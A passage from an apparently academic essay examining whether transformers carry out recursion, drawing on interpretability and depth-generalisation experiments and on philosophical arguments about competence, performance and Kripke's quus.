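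For two-hop questions, the expected order held. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 5 on average, at the position of the question's subject, and the answer around layer 10, at the last position. With four hops, however, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. A strict sequence of hops cannot explain why the answer appeared before a bridge entity it depends on. The results for GPT-J were more mixed. With three hops, the answer appeared slightly before the second bridge entity. With four, it appeared after all the bridge entities at the subject's position, though that average covers only 42 questions.

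Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's early layers recall many loosely associated facts, some prompted by the wording of the question, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. On their account, the model does not work through the facts one by one. For instance, a question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers, and one of them might be readable before the model has identified the country.

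To test whether the models use the early answer, the researchers replaced vectors with ones from a run on a corrupted question. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer vectors at the end of the question had a greater effect than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3, the effect at the end of the question was much weaker. The early answer may therefore be little more than a guess in Llama 3, the stronger model, whose final answer may still depend mostly on the subject and the bridge entities. The method of reading vectors also adds some doubt, because the model processes the copied vector further in the new prompt and might produce an entity that the vector did not yet contain.

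These findings are consistent with the two-hop experiments, where the order was as expected. But they are a reason not to assume that a network with a two-stage circuit for two hops has a four-stage circuit for four hops.

### Copied rules and reused rules

The table applies the four tests to the networks whose mechanisms researchers have built or reconstructed in most detail.

| Network | Right results | Real intermediate steps | One rule reused | Extension |
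|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finder | On 99.7% of 16-node trees | Yes, up to five edges | No | No |
| Bracket matcher with D + 1 layers | Up to depth D | Yes | No, but identical copies | No |
| Bracket predictor with two layers | Up to depth D | Only the depth and the top of the stack | No | No |
| Adding one, highest digit first | Except for numbers with only 1s | No | No | No |
| Two-hop recall | If the second fact was a second hop in training | Yes | No | No |

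None of the five has a reused rule, meaning a single set of weights that carries out every step, but the reasons differ. The network that adds one does not follow the recursive rule at all. The path-finder applies what looks like the same rule in up to five layers, each time finding the edge that ends at the current node and copying the node at its other end. This is a copied rule, because each of these layers carries out the step with separate weights.

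One could argue that copying a rule across layers counts as repeating it, because a rule is a way of getting from an input to an output. If five layers do this in the same way, the network would have applied one rule five times. This argument is strongest for the bracket matcher, whose layers have identical weights, because a loop that ran one of those layers three times would perform exactly the same calculations.

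However, the two-hop experiments show a practical drawback of separate copies: a fact that only the lower layers have learned can't be used for a second hop. The path-finder mostly avoids this problem because its facts are in the prompt and only the lookup needs copying. Even so, its last two layers perform another task for long paths. A copied rule may give the same answers as a reused one up to the number of copies, but the test of one reused rule excludes copies because the difference affects which problems a network can solve.

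An experiment could test whether two layers contain copies of the same rule. Researchers could replace the weights of the path-finder's attention head in layer 4 with those from layer 3. If the network still climbed the tree, the two heads would be interchangeable. Inserting an extra copy of the layer might then let the last position climb six edges instead of five. Causal scrubbing can't determine whether the layers share a rule, because it swaps a layer's outputs between two trees without moving the weights.

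A failed swap would be harder to interpret, since two layers might apply the same rule to vectors in different formats. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with its vector at layer 1 when the entity appears in the text. The similarity was about zero, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Upper-layer weights would therefore probably fail in the lower layers even if the rule were the same, unless researchers first translated between the formats.

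For stored facts, an edit would be more informative than a swap. Suppose someone changed Michelle's year of birth from 1964 to 1970 in the lower layers only. If both hops used the same stored fact, the model would answer 1970 whether asked about Michelle or about Barack's wife. If the upper layers had their own copy, the model would answer 1970 when asked about Michelle directly but still answer 1964 when asked about Barack's wife.

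Two experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues come close to this. In one, they trained only the upper layers on the held-back facts, presenting them as internal vectors instead of words. The training included no examples of two-hop questions. The network then did much better on questions whose second hop was a held-back fact, which supports the view that the upper layers had lacked their own copy of those facts.

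In the other, they made the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, so the network ran one block of layers twice, as a looped transformer does. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights helped. Here, accuracy on combinations of two held-back facts rose from near chance to 84%, and to 97% when only the second fact was held back. The gains were smaller for a Llama-style network, which reached 54% and 83%, and for facts in natural language. The similarity between the two vectors for the bridge entity rose from about zero to 0.81, so sharing weights had put the intermediate result into a format that the same layers could use as input. A fact stored once could then serve for either hop. The researchers ran the block only twice, so it is not known whether a third run would give a third hop.

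## What happens on problems deeper than those in training

An ordinary transformer cannot use more layers on a deeper problem, so researchers cannot test it for extension. They test depth generalisation instead, and many networks do badly at it. There are two main explanations.

A transformer may fail on problems deeper than those in training because it has too few layers. It may have learned a general method, such as resolving one level of nesting per layer, but run out of layers before reaching the outermost level. Another possible cause is depth-specific learning, in which the network learns a method that works only at the depths covered in training. For example, a network with a separate internal code for each nesting depth from one to eight may have no usable code for depth nine, and extra layers would not supply one.

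The two explanations can both be true of the same network, but they predict different results. If the number of layers is the limit, a network with more layers should solve deeper problems after the same training, and a network with very few should fail even at depths it was trained on. If the network learned to solve only problems of the depths it saw in training, it should start to fail on problems slightly deeper than those, however many layers it has, and training on deeper examples should help without added layers.

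### Nested expressions

He trained small GPT-2-style networks to evaluate Boolean expressions with at most five operators. He then tested them on expressions with up to 14 operators, sorted by length and depth. Some of the results are below. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Nesting depth | 5 operators | 6 operators | 7 operators | 10 operators | 13 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
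| 5 | 98% | 82% | 57% | 62% | 56% |
| 6 | – | 64% | 54% | 54% | 58% |
| 7 | – | – | 48% | 51% | 52% |

He summarises the pattern with correlations, where −1 means that accuracy falls in a straight line as the other quantity rises and 0 means no such trend. Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth among expressions of equal length, but only −0.21 with length among expressions of equal depth. He concludes that depth is a far greater obstacle than length.

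The table supports a weaker conclusion, that both depth and length matter in this experiment. A correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how steep it is, and each of the depth correlations rests on only three or four depths. The length correlations also leave out the expressions with five operators, the only length in the table that training covered. Including them strengthens the correlation with length from −0.31 to about −0.60 at depth four, and from −0.18 to about −0.50 at depth five. Most of the accuracy lost to length is lost with the first two extra operators. At depth four, which the training data included, going from five operators to seven lowers accuracy by 30 points. With seven operators, going from depth four to depth seven lowers it by another 22 points, to the level of guessing.

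He also compared networks of different sizes on expressions up to ten levels deep. The accuracy of 4-layer and 8-layer networks differed by at most one point at every depth. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation that each layer can resolve only one level. If that were right, the 4-layer network should start to fail at depth five and the 8-layer network at depth nine, but their accuracy fell together. The comparison better fits another explanation in the same paper, that the networks rely on surface patterns and larger ones memorise more elaborate patterns.

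His readings from the middle layers of a 6-layer network also don't show it resolving one level per layer. He applied the logit lens to one example at each depth. The score for the correct answer first reached 0.9 at layer 5 for expressions of depth two, three and four, and at layer 6 for depth five. Scores in the lower layers tended to be worse for deeper expressions, but a network that resolved one level per layer should have settled the depth-two expression by layer 2.

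*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of layers and the depth of the training data separately. The networks read "nested plans", in which 48 subgoals of eight types open and close like brackets. At each closing bracket, the network has to name the type of subgoal being closed, and all the other tokens are given. Every plan has 194 tokens, whether it is two levels deep or twenty.

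The networks had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. One further design had two layers but was wide enough to have about as many parameters as the 12-layer network. The researchers trained each design on plans with a maximum depth of two, four, six or eight, drawing the depths in equal proportions, and used two ways of representing positions. This gave 120 trained networks. For each one, they recorded the greatest depth at which it solved at least half the plans. These are the results for the 114 networks in designs that reliably learned their training depths:

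| Deepest plans in training | Deepest plans solved at least half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 levels | 2 levels |
| 4 levels | 4 to 5 levels |
| 6 levels | 6 to 9 levels |
| 8 levels | 9 to 12 levels |

The limit depended on the depth of the training plans, and neither the number of layers nor the width systematically affected it. A 12-layer network trained on plans of up to two levels failed at three, while a 2-layer network trained on plans of up to eight levels could solve nine. The 12-layer network therefore can't have failed because it had too few layers for three levels. Yao and colleagues' two-layer bracket predictor leads to the same conclusion.

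The paper's theory assumes that the number of layers limits how deep a search one forward pass can resolve. The experiment doesn't refute such a limit, but it shows that these networks failed for another reason before they could have reached it.

The scoring may make the failures look more complete than they are. A plan counts as solved only if the network names all 48 types correctly. If mistakes were independent, a network that named 98.6% of the types correctly would solve only about half the plans. The networks solved at most 4% of plans beyond their limits, which would still be compatible with naming about 93% of the types correctly. The mistakes are probably not independent, because brackets at unfamiliar depths should be harder, so a network may still process the familiar levels of a deep plan correctly.

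If learning is depth-specific, training on deeper examples should help even without more layers. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, tested this with a 2-layer transformer that judged whether a string was a legal arithmetic expression. The training strings had at most 12 symbols, and few had two or more levels of brackets. The network was always right on 1,000-symbol strings without nesting, but it wrongly rejected the five-symbol string ((id)), where "id" stands for a number. When expressions with two to four levels made up about 30% of the training data, a network of the same design accepted expressions with up to seven levels.

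This network, with only two layers, did well on brackets nested three levels deeper than any in its training. However, the test strings made up only of nested brackets were all legal, so a network that had merely started accepting too many strings would also have done well on them. The added examples also lowered accuracy on strings of 1,000 symbols from 100% to 75%.

### Chains of rules

The early claims that transformers can handle proof depths not seen in training came from the RuleTaker experiments by Clark and colleagues. Vompa and Tammet recount that later work, including the SimpleLogic study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, found that such networks often relied on statistical clues.

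A good score on deeper problems can be misleading, as a comparison in Vompa and Tammet's paper shows. They generated problems using two methods from Zhang, Li and colleagues. One picks facts and rules at random. The other arranges the propositions in levels, decides in advance which should be provable, and adds distracting rules. An 8-layer network trained on random problems with at most six rounds of forward chaining was 77% accurate on random problems with seven to twelve rounds. On layered problems with seven to twelve rounds, it was 48% accurate, which is no better than guessing. It was only 57% accurate even on layered problems with six rounds or fewer. Most of its apparent success on deeper proofs therefore came from something peculiar to the random problems.

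Vompa and Tammet used three remedies. The first two, described earlier, were adding copies of problems altered to have the opposite answer and removing the causal mask within the problem statement. The third was training the same network both to answer directly and to write out a derivation, in the hope that both tasks would use the same internal steps. They used all three to train networks with 8 to 128 layers on random problems of up to six rounds. The table gives the networks' accuracy on layered problems with at most 30 propositions.

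| Layers | Direct answer, up to 6 rounds | Direct answer, 7 to 12 rounds | Chain of thought, 7 to 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 96 | 99.8% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Within the trained range, more layers closed the gap between direct answers and chain of thought. Vompa and Tammet counted the gap as closed when direct answers came within one point of chain of thought at every depth and stayed there as they added layers. Closing it took 48 layers on the layered problems and 16 on the random ones. Beyond the trained range, the gap on layered problems shrank from 24 points to five but didn't close.

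The accuracy gap between direct answers and chain of thought closed beyond the trained range in only one setting, on random problems with up to 60 propositions, twice as many as in training. The 128-layer network was 88.9% accurate there when it answered directly and 81.0% accurate with chain of thought. The gap closed partly because chain-of-thought accuracy had fallen from 86.2% with 48 layers.

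The extra layers did help on deeper problems, which depth-specific learning alone would not explain. But the improvement was uneven. Beyond the trained range, 16 layers did slightly worse than 8, and 96 did worse than 64. Some of this may be chance, since accuracy on these problems had a standard deviation of about four points among 8-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

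A comparison within the trained range gives better evidence that networks can have too few layers. Vompa and Tammet tested networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers on random problems that needed six rounds. When every rule had one premise, accuracy was 85%, 92% and 95%. When every rule had three premises, it was 59%, 60% and 81%. The networks had trained on problems of this depth, so the shallow networks' low scores are hard to attribute to learning that works only at the depths seen in training.

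Doubling may work well only for rules with one premise, which would explain the difference between the two kinds of rule. Readings from inside the 8-layer network fit this explanation. With one-premise rules, the number of layers needed for the answer to settle was usually about log₂ of the proof depth, or three layers for six rounds. With three-premise rules, the answer took about as many layers to settle as there were rounds.

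However, extra layers were of little use without practice in writing derivations. When Vompa and Tammet left out that practice, accuracy on layered problems within the trained range was 66% with 8 layers, 54% with 16 and 62% with 32. Adding attention heads or training for longer also made little difference on the deeper layered problems. The original 8-layer network scored 62.7%, compared with 63.0% for one with four times as many attention heads and 64.6% for one trained four times as long.

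If a network carries out one round of forward chaining per layer, eight layers should be enough for six rounds, but networks needed 48 to match chain of thought on layered problems. Vompa and Tammet say they can't explain why so many layers were necessary, but suggest that the networks may mix forward chaining with the joining of rules.

### Hops and function calls

A similar pattern appears when networks have to follow several hops. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) mainly concerns networks that reuse their layers, but it also covers ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers. A 4-layer transformer had learned to combine only two or three hops, although its training data included longer chains. As they did for Vompa and Tammet, extra layers helped within the trained range, letting the larger networks handle more of its hop counts, but here none of them succeeded on questions more complex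 than those in training.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven pretrained language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. The models had to work out the value of nested function calls. For example, if lamp adds 2 to its input, door calls lamp and adds 3, and bell calls door and adds 1, then bell(4) is 10. Answers were limited to eight tokens, which left no room to write out the steps. Each prompt included four worked examples, and comment lines kept the number of lines the same for every chain of calls.

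The 11 models were 88% to 100% accurate with one function, at most 52% with four, and at most 15% with eight. Each function adds 1, 2 or 3, so a model could do about as well on eight functions by always adding 16, which would be right about 17% of the time if the three numbers were equally common. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, was at least 80% accurate on chains of three functions. Three others reached that accuracy with two functions, and the remaining seven with only one.

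Listing the whole chain of function calls in the prompt changed a model's average accuracy by at most nine points. But when a program ran the model separately on each function, accuracy on chains of eight functions rose to between 43% and 99% for eight of the models. So those models could carry out the individual steps, at least most of the time, but could not chain them within a short answer.

Vompa and Tammet found a comparable gap in pretrained models with about 30 billion parameters. On layered rule problems that took two or more rounds, the models' direct answers were no better than guessing, but Qwen 3 was consistently more than 90% accurate when it wrote out its steps.

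Such results are less helpful for choosing between the explanations, because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems of each depth were in these models' training data. The models have dozens of layers, many more than the number of functions they could follow, but they may use several layers to read the question and produce the answer, and more than one layer for each step. These results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are much newer.

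### Too few layers, or a method learned only for trained depths

The experiments differ in what the researchers varied, so no single one settles the matter.

| Experiment | Effect of more layers | Effect of deeper training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions, He | At most one point, from 4 to 8 layers | Not varied |
| Nested plans, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | None, from 2 to 12 layers | Limit rose from 2 levels to between 9 and 12 |
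| Legal expressions, Wei | Not varied | Limit rose from 1 level to 7, with two layers |
| Rule problems, Vompa and Tammet | Large within the trained range, uneven beyond it | Not varied |
| Hops, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* | Better within the trained range, no success beyond it | Not varied |

The results on nested plans and legal expressions support depth-specific learning, because deeper examples helped when the number of layers stayed the same. The comparison of network sizes by He also supports it. The short-answer tests on pretrained models fit either explanation. The rule problems are the best evidence that networks can have too few layers.

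Much of the disagreement between these results probably comes from differences between the tasks. A transformer needs only two layers to match brackets of several types up to a generous depth, so if a twelve-layer network fails at this, the likely cause is what it learned, not a lack of layers. Rule problems with several premises have no known shortcut of this kind, so the number of layers matters even at depths seen in training.

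A network's performance also follows its number of layers on tasks that need a known number of them. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) tests networks on a series of artificial languages, each of which requires more layers than the one before, according to a logical theory of transformers. In most cases, networks reached 100% accuracy when the theory predicted they had enough layers, and they also succeeded on strings twice as long as those in training. The results did not match the predictions perfectly, and the paper mentions width, the variety of the data and the difficulty of training deeper networks as other possible influences.

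The number of layers therefore limits how deep a problem a network can solve, and training determines how close the network gets to that limit. The limit depends on the method as well as the task. A network can combine levels in pairs, so He's 4-layer networks may have had enough layers for six levels without learning a method that could handle them.

It takes both explanations to account for Vompa and Tammet's results beyond the trained range. Adding layers raised accuracy on deeper layered problems from 63% to 93%. But the largest network had 128 layers, more than ten times as many as twelve rounds of forward chaining should need. If training had put a copy of the same rule into every layer, that network should have had no trouble with twelve rounds. It still got 7% of the deeper problems wrong, and almost none of the shallower ones, which suggests that its method remained partly tied to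 the depths in its training data.

### Whether failure on deeper problems rules out recursion

A network's failure on deeper problems does not by itself show that it wasn't using recursion on the shallower ones. That would follow only if depth caused the failure and a recursive method would have succeeded, and either assumption can be false.

Length could also explain He's result, because an expression needs at least as many operators as it has levels, so every test expression with more than five levels was also longer than any in training. The other experiments on nesting control for length better. Wei's network failed on a string of five symbols, well within its training lengths, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave all their plans the same length. Vompa and Tammet did not fix the exact length, but they varied size and depth separately. For their 8-layer network, doubling the maximum number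 of propositions lowered accuracy on layered problems within the trained depths from 86% to 81%. Keeping the original maximum but using problems that needed more than six rounds lowered accuracy to 63%.

Holding length fixed does not completely isolate the effect of depth. If two plans have 48 subgoals each, the one whose subgoals are deeper on average also has a higher average number of brackets between each opening bracket and its partner. A network may therefore fail because it has to look further back rather than because it has to keep track of more levels.

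The way a network represents positions can also make it fail. In GPT-2's standard design, the network learns a separate vector for each position during training. An expression with five operators has at most 11 symbols. If He kept this design, the networks never learned vectors for later positions, including those where they had to answer for most longer expressions. This could explain why accuracy fell so sharply with one or two extra operators.

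Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar position numbers alone can hurt a transformer's performance. They trained transformers on Countdown, a puzzle in which the network writes out a search for a way to reach a target number. They then raised the position numbers by 16 without changing the puzzles, so the problems were no deeper. A network with a separate vector for each position had solved 53% of the puzzles, and its success rate fell by 40 percentage points. A network with rotary encoding, which represents only the distances between positions, solved exactly the same puzzles as before.

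Position encoding can also make layers seem more important than they are. On the Countdown puzzles, networks with more layers beat wider networks by up to 11 points when each position had its own vector, but by less than one point with rotary encoding. In the experiment with nested plans, both encodings gave similar limits, so position encoding does not explain those failures.

The balance of the training data is a third possible cause. Wei's training data contained few expressions with two or more levels, so the network's failure on ((id)) may show only that training rarely required it to handle nesting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used equal proportions of each training depth, and Vompa and Tammet used the same number of problems with each answer at every depth. Their networks still had trouble with problems deeper than those in training, so a shortage of the deepest training problems cannot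 be the whole explanation.

A system that reuses a rule can still fail because a problem is too deep. Wei's paper mainly studies a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all apply the same small learned rule repeatedly until the grid stops changing. The automaton has no fixed number of rounds and passes the test of one reused rule by design. Yet after ordinary training it failed, like the transformer, on expressions with two or more levels, because the rule it had learned did not cover nesting. When Wei added expressions with two to four levels to the training data, the automaton reached ten levels on purely nested strings.

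A reused rule can also fail because small errors build up. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had a program pass one function at a time to Mistral-Small-24B, the model answered 70% of chains with 24 functions correctly. That implies it got about 98.5% of the individual steps right, if the errors were independent. A similar system for Boolean expressions repeatedly finds the innermost parts and replaces them with their values. At depth 12 it was more accurate than a network that answered in one pass (67% compared with 52%), but it still got about a third of the expressions wrong.

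The shape of the decline can help distinguish these cases. If a system applies the same slightly unreliable step at each level, its accuracy should fall gradually, at roughly the same rate before and after the greatest depth it was trained on. If it learned a method for particular depths, its accuracy should stay high until near that depth and then drop sharply. The nested plans fit the second pattern, because networks that solved at least 90% of plans at every trained depth solved almost none a few levels deeper. This comparison needs results at every depth, which an average over seven to twelve rounds doesn't provide.

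How strongly failure on deeper problems counts against recursion therefore depends on the definition. Under the strict definition, which includes extension to deeper cases, the failure counts directly, whatever its cause. A defect in position encoding would, however, be easier to repair than a missing method. Under the moderate definition, which requires one reused rule, the failure is only indirect evidence, and Wei's automaton shows that it can mislead. The evidence is stronger when length, position encoding and data balance are controlled and the limit moves with the training depth, as it did for the nested plans. Those networks most likely did not learn a single rule that they could apply at any level.

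Under the permissive definition, failure on deeper problems doesn't show whether the network performs recursion at the depths where it succeeds. A network trained on plans of up to eight levels might compute the intermediate steps at those depths, as the unrolled factorial program does, or it might handle each depth in some other way. Its accuracy at depth thirteen would be equally poor in both cases.

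## Whether a limit on depth disqualifies a system: people, computers and transformers

Laptops and people also fail on problems that are deep enough. A program that computes factorials by calling itself stops with an error when its stack is full, and most readers lose track of a sentence once it has a few clauses nested inside one another. This suggests an argument in defence of transformers:

1. Every physical system has limited memory and time, so each one fails beyond some depth.
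2. We still say, correctly, that laptops run recursive programs and that people reason deductively.
3. A limit on depth therefore cannot by itself disqualify a transformer.

The argument answers the objection that a transformer cannot perform recursion because it must fail at some depth. It leaves open whether a transformer's limit differs in kind from a laptop's, in a way that disqualifies only the transformer.

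### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in the 1960s between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion, with limited memory and imperfect attention.

The standard example is centre-embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another. In "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died, but few people work this out at first hearing. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) defends the older explanation that English grammar allows such sentences but they overload working memory. The difficulty grows with each level, and it can change if a pronoun replaces the innermost noun, as in "the cat that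 I chased". A rule of grammar that simply banned deep embedding would explain neither fact. By contrast, people just judge "John ate apple the", which does break a rule of grammar, to be bad.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used the distinction to argue against neural networks. They defended the "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, against the connectionist view that it consists of activity in networks of simple units. They point out that people often handle language better when they have more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. None of these teaches grammar, so the person presumably had the knowledge already and lacked the means to use it. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this with addition. Someone who knows how to add knows enough to do sums of any length, although nobody will ever do more than a finite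 number of them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn then consider what happens when a machine gets more memory. A Turing machine keeps its program separate from its tape, so a longer tape leaves the program unchanged. A connectionist network of the time gained memory by adding units, which changed its connections and made it a different machine. They conclude that such a network has no unbounded competence that limited resources keep it from using in full.

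The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have an unbounded competence. They noted that people handle sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" far worse than a parsing program does, and said that a theory of the mind should explain this limited ability instead of a flawless one. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that an unbounded competence with restricted resources would produce the same failures. Since both accounts fit the failures, better evidence comes from seeing how people perform with more resources. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that no argument can settle in advance whether to idealise people as having an unbounded competence, and they judged an idealisation by whether it leads to successful science.

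### More memory, more layers or a longer text

For a laptop, the extra resource is memory, because someone can enlarge the stack without changing the program. For a transformer, it could be more layers or a longer text.

Adding layers to a transformer provides more serial steps, but each new layer needs weights, and the existing network doesn't normally determine them. Someone has to train the larger network or choose its weights, so the result is a different machine, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said of added units. The hand-built bracket matcher by Yao and colleagues is an exception, because it can be extended with another copy of the same layer.

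Giving a transformer a longer text is more like giving a Turing machine a longer tape. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can process a hundred tokens or ten thousand with no added weights, provided that its way of representing positions still works. This makes it closer to a Turing machine than the networks of the 1980s were. However, a Turing machine with more tape can also run for longer, whereas a forward pass ends after the same number of layers however long the text is.

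| System | Added resource | Effect on deeper problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop running a recursive program | Memory and running time | The same program solves them |
| Person | Time, pencil and paper | The person often does better with the same knowledge |
| Forward pass | Longer text | More parallel work, no more serial steps |
| Forward pass | More layers | More serial steps, usually with newly trained weights |

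The classical reply therefore applies to transformers as well as to older networks, but for transformers it concerns serial steps instead of memory. The circuit theorems support this, if the usual conjectures hold.

Laptops don't always pass this test either. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits and discard the higher bits of a longer result. A recursive factorial program of this kind correctly returns 479,001,600 for 12, but for 13 it returns 1,932,053,504 instead of 6,227,020,800. More memory would not help, because the 32-bit limit is part of the program. Programmers would still call the program recursive, because it calls itself for 13 just as it does for 12. Everyday usage here follows the moderate definition, which requires one reused rule but not success on deeper cases.

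### Plus and quus

The classical reply assumes that a laptop's program is a program for factorials, or for addition, at every size, and that only a lack of resources keeps it from handling larger cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned whether any fact about a finite system could make this true. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he defined an operation called "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. Asked for 68 plus 57, they will probably say 125, where quus would give 5, but their earlier answers don't show that they meant plus all along.

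The unrolled factorial program with eight copies is a real example of something like quus, because anyone who tested it only up to 8 could mistake it for a program that computes every factorial. Similarly, a network's correct answers on formulas up to five levels deep are compatible with countless functions that give different answers at level six.

Kripke thought that computers faced the same problem. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, a post on a philosopher's blog, traces this argument to a footnote in the book and to unpublished lectures. On this argument, a machine's wiring doesn't show which function it computes, because real machines overheat, wear out and run out of memory. If a machine returns 5 for 68 plus 57, an engineer who takes it for an adding machine will say it has malfunctioned, while one who takes it for a quus machine will say it is working correctly. The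 physical events are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to assume a function before calling anything a malfunction.

As Stabler (1987) describes the difficulty in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, there is no non-circular way to claim that a physical system computes a particular function with infinitely many inputs. But Stabler thinks the standard account of physical computation can avoid both the criticism and the circularity.

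The quus argument causes problems for both sides. If it succeeds, no fact about a laptop makes it a machine for computing factorials of every size, so the classical reply can no longer rely on the contrast between an unbounded program and a bounded memory. But the defender of transformers also relied on what we say about laptops, and can't keep that premise while using Kripke to undermine the description of laptops as unbounded. If the argument fails because a machine's mechanism shows which function it computes, then a transformer's mechanism matters too, and its correct answers are not enough to show which function it computes.

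### When a mechanism supports the idealisation

A description of a mechanism rules out more than a list of answers does, because it also covers how each step leads to the next. Such a description is also not an arbitrary label. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives an account on which a physical system must meet very strong conditions to implement a given automaton. This account helps establish what a finite machine does. Extending the description to depths the machine cannot reach requires ignoring one of the machine's limits and checking whether the rest of the description still determines an answer.

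The instructions of the recursive factorial program determine what it would do at every depth if memory were unlimited. The instruction that stores a pending multiplication is the same for the tenth record on the stack and the nine-hundredth, and it does not refer to the stack's size. Engineers can check part of this by installing more memory and running the program. Kripke could object that they will only ever check finitely many cases, and that they chose to treat memory as a limit and the instructions as the program. Both points are fair, but physicists also choose what to ignore when they calculate how a ball would roll without friction.

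Fodor and Pylyshyn also mention simplicity. On their more cautious formulation, nobody has to assume an infinite capacity at the start, because it can follow from the theory that covers the most cases with the fewest independent principles. For example, if a grammar allows a noun phrase to contain a relative clause and a relative clause to contain a noun phrase, those two rules already permit embedding of any depth. A grammar that stopped at three levels would need another rule.

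Most transformers fare worse by this standard. In the path-finding network that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed, the last two layers do more than climb the tree, so nothing determines what a seventh layer would do if the six-layer limit were removed. In the bracket matcher, by contrast, "repeat this layer" completely describes the matching stage, and the number of repetitions is a separate fact. A fixed number of layers therefore does not always prevent the idealisation, which depends on whether the layers carry out one rule. Researchers have not shown that they do in any of the trained networks described earlier.

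### How people cope with nested sentences

The comparison with people depends on how well people handle deep nesting, and on whether their failures come from a shortage of resources. In ordinary use, people hardly ever nest clauses deeply. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The greatest depth in writing was three, and multiple centre-embedding was practically absent from speech. Karlsson takes the regularities as evidence against the common view that grammar places no limit on embedding.

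The numbers are compatible with that conclusion but do not prove it. Writers avoid sentences that readers will not understand, so deep embedding would be rare even if the grammar allowed it. If each further level makes a sentence much less likely, a collection may simply be too small to contain an example of the fourth level. Evidence that difficulty increases gradually, and that time and paper help people, bears more directly on why they stop.

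Experiments can test sentences that hardly anyone would write. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 could match verbs to their subjects. In "The keys that the man holds are", for example, "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the singular and plural forms of each verb. The largest model was almost always right on sentences like this one.

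The researchers then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". All four models chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject, so distance alone cannot explain the errors on the inner verb.

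This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the transformers fell below chance in only one combination of singular and plural nouns. They also made more mistakes with singular subjects in general, which may have contributed. The number of layers probably didn't cause the failure, since models with 12 to 48 layers all failed in the same condition. Lakretz and colleagues compared the models with people from an earlier study in Italian. Those people performed above chance on these sentences, but they also found the inner verb harder than the outer one.

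Andrew Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions and the models had not. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes Lampinen's experiments with two versions of the language model Chinchilla, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. He put two example sentences in the prompt, which gave the models less information than the people had received. The smaller model then did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost every structure, and both models improved significantly with eight examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that Lampinen also found that people seemed to be near chance on their first few difficult sentences, even after training.

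Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. But eight examples worked better than two on the same models, and examples in a prompt don't change the weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that people already had the knowledge they needed because they do better with time and paper. One could make a similar inference here, but it is weaker because examples may teach a model a pattern for the task as well as bring out knowledge it already had. Millière argues more generally that it may be premature to use the distinction between competence and performance to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics.

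### Results from newer models

Later experiments have tested whether people and models understand more deeply nested sentences. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, used sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by the question "Who did the student like?" People answered 32.3% of these questions correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 90%, and Llama-90B, without written reasoning, scored 88%. o3 and GPT-5, which always do some reasoning before they answer, both scored 98%.

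People worked under much harder conditions than the models. Each person saw the sentence one word at a time, at half-second intervals, and then had five seconds to answer. They couldn't look back, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier word. People therefore lacked the resources that Fodor and Pylyshyn say improve human performance, so their low score is weak evidence of what they could do with the sentence on paper.

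The models' high scores are also limited evidence that they can handle nesting. The question was always about the innermost clause, and in the example the answer is in the unbroken phrase "the teacher that the student liked". A model could find the answer without connecting "called" or "sat" to the right nouns.

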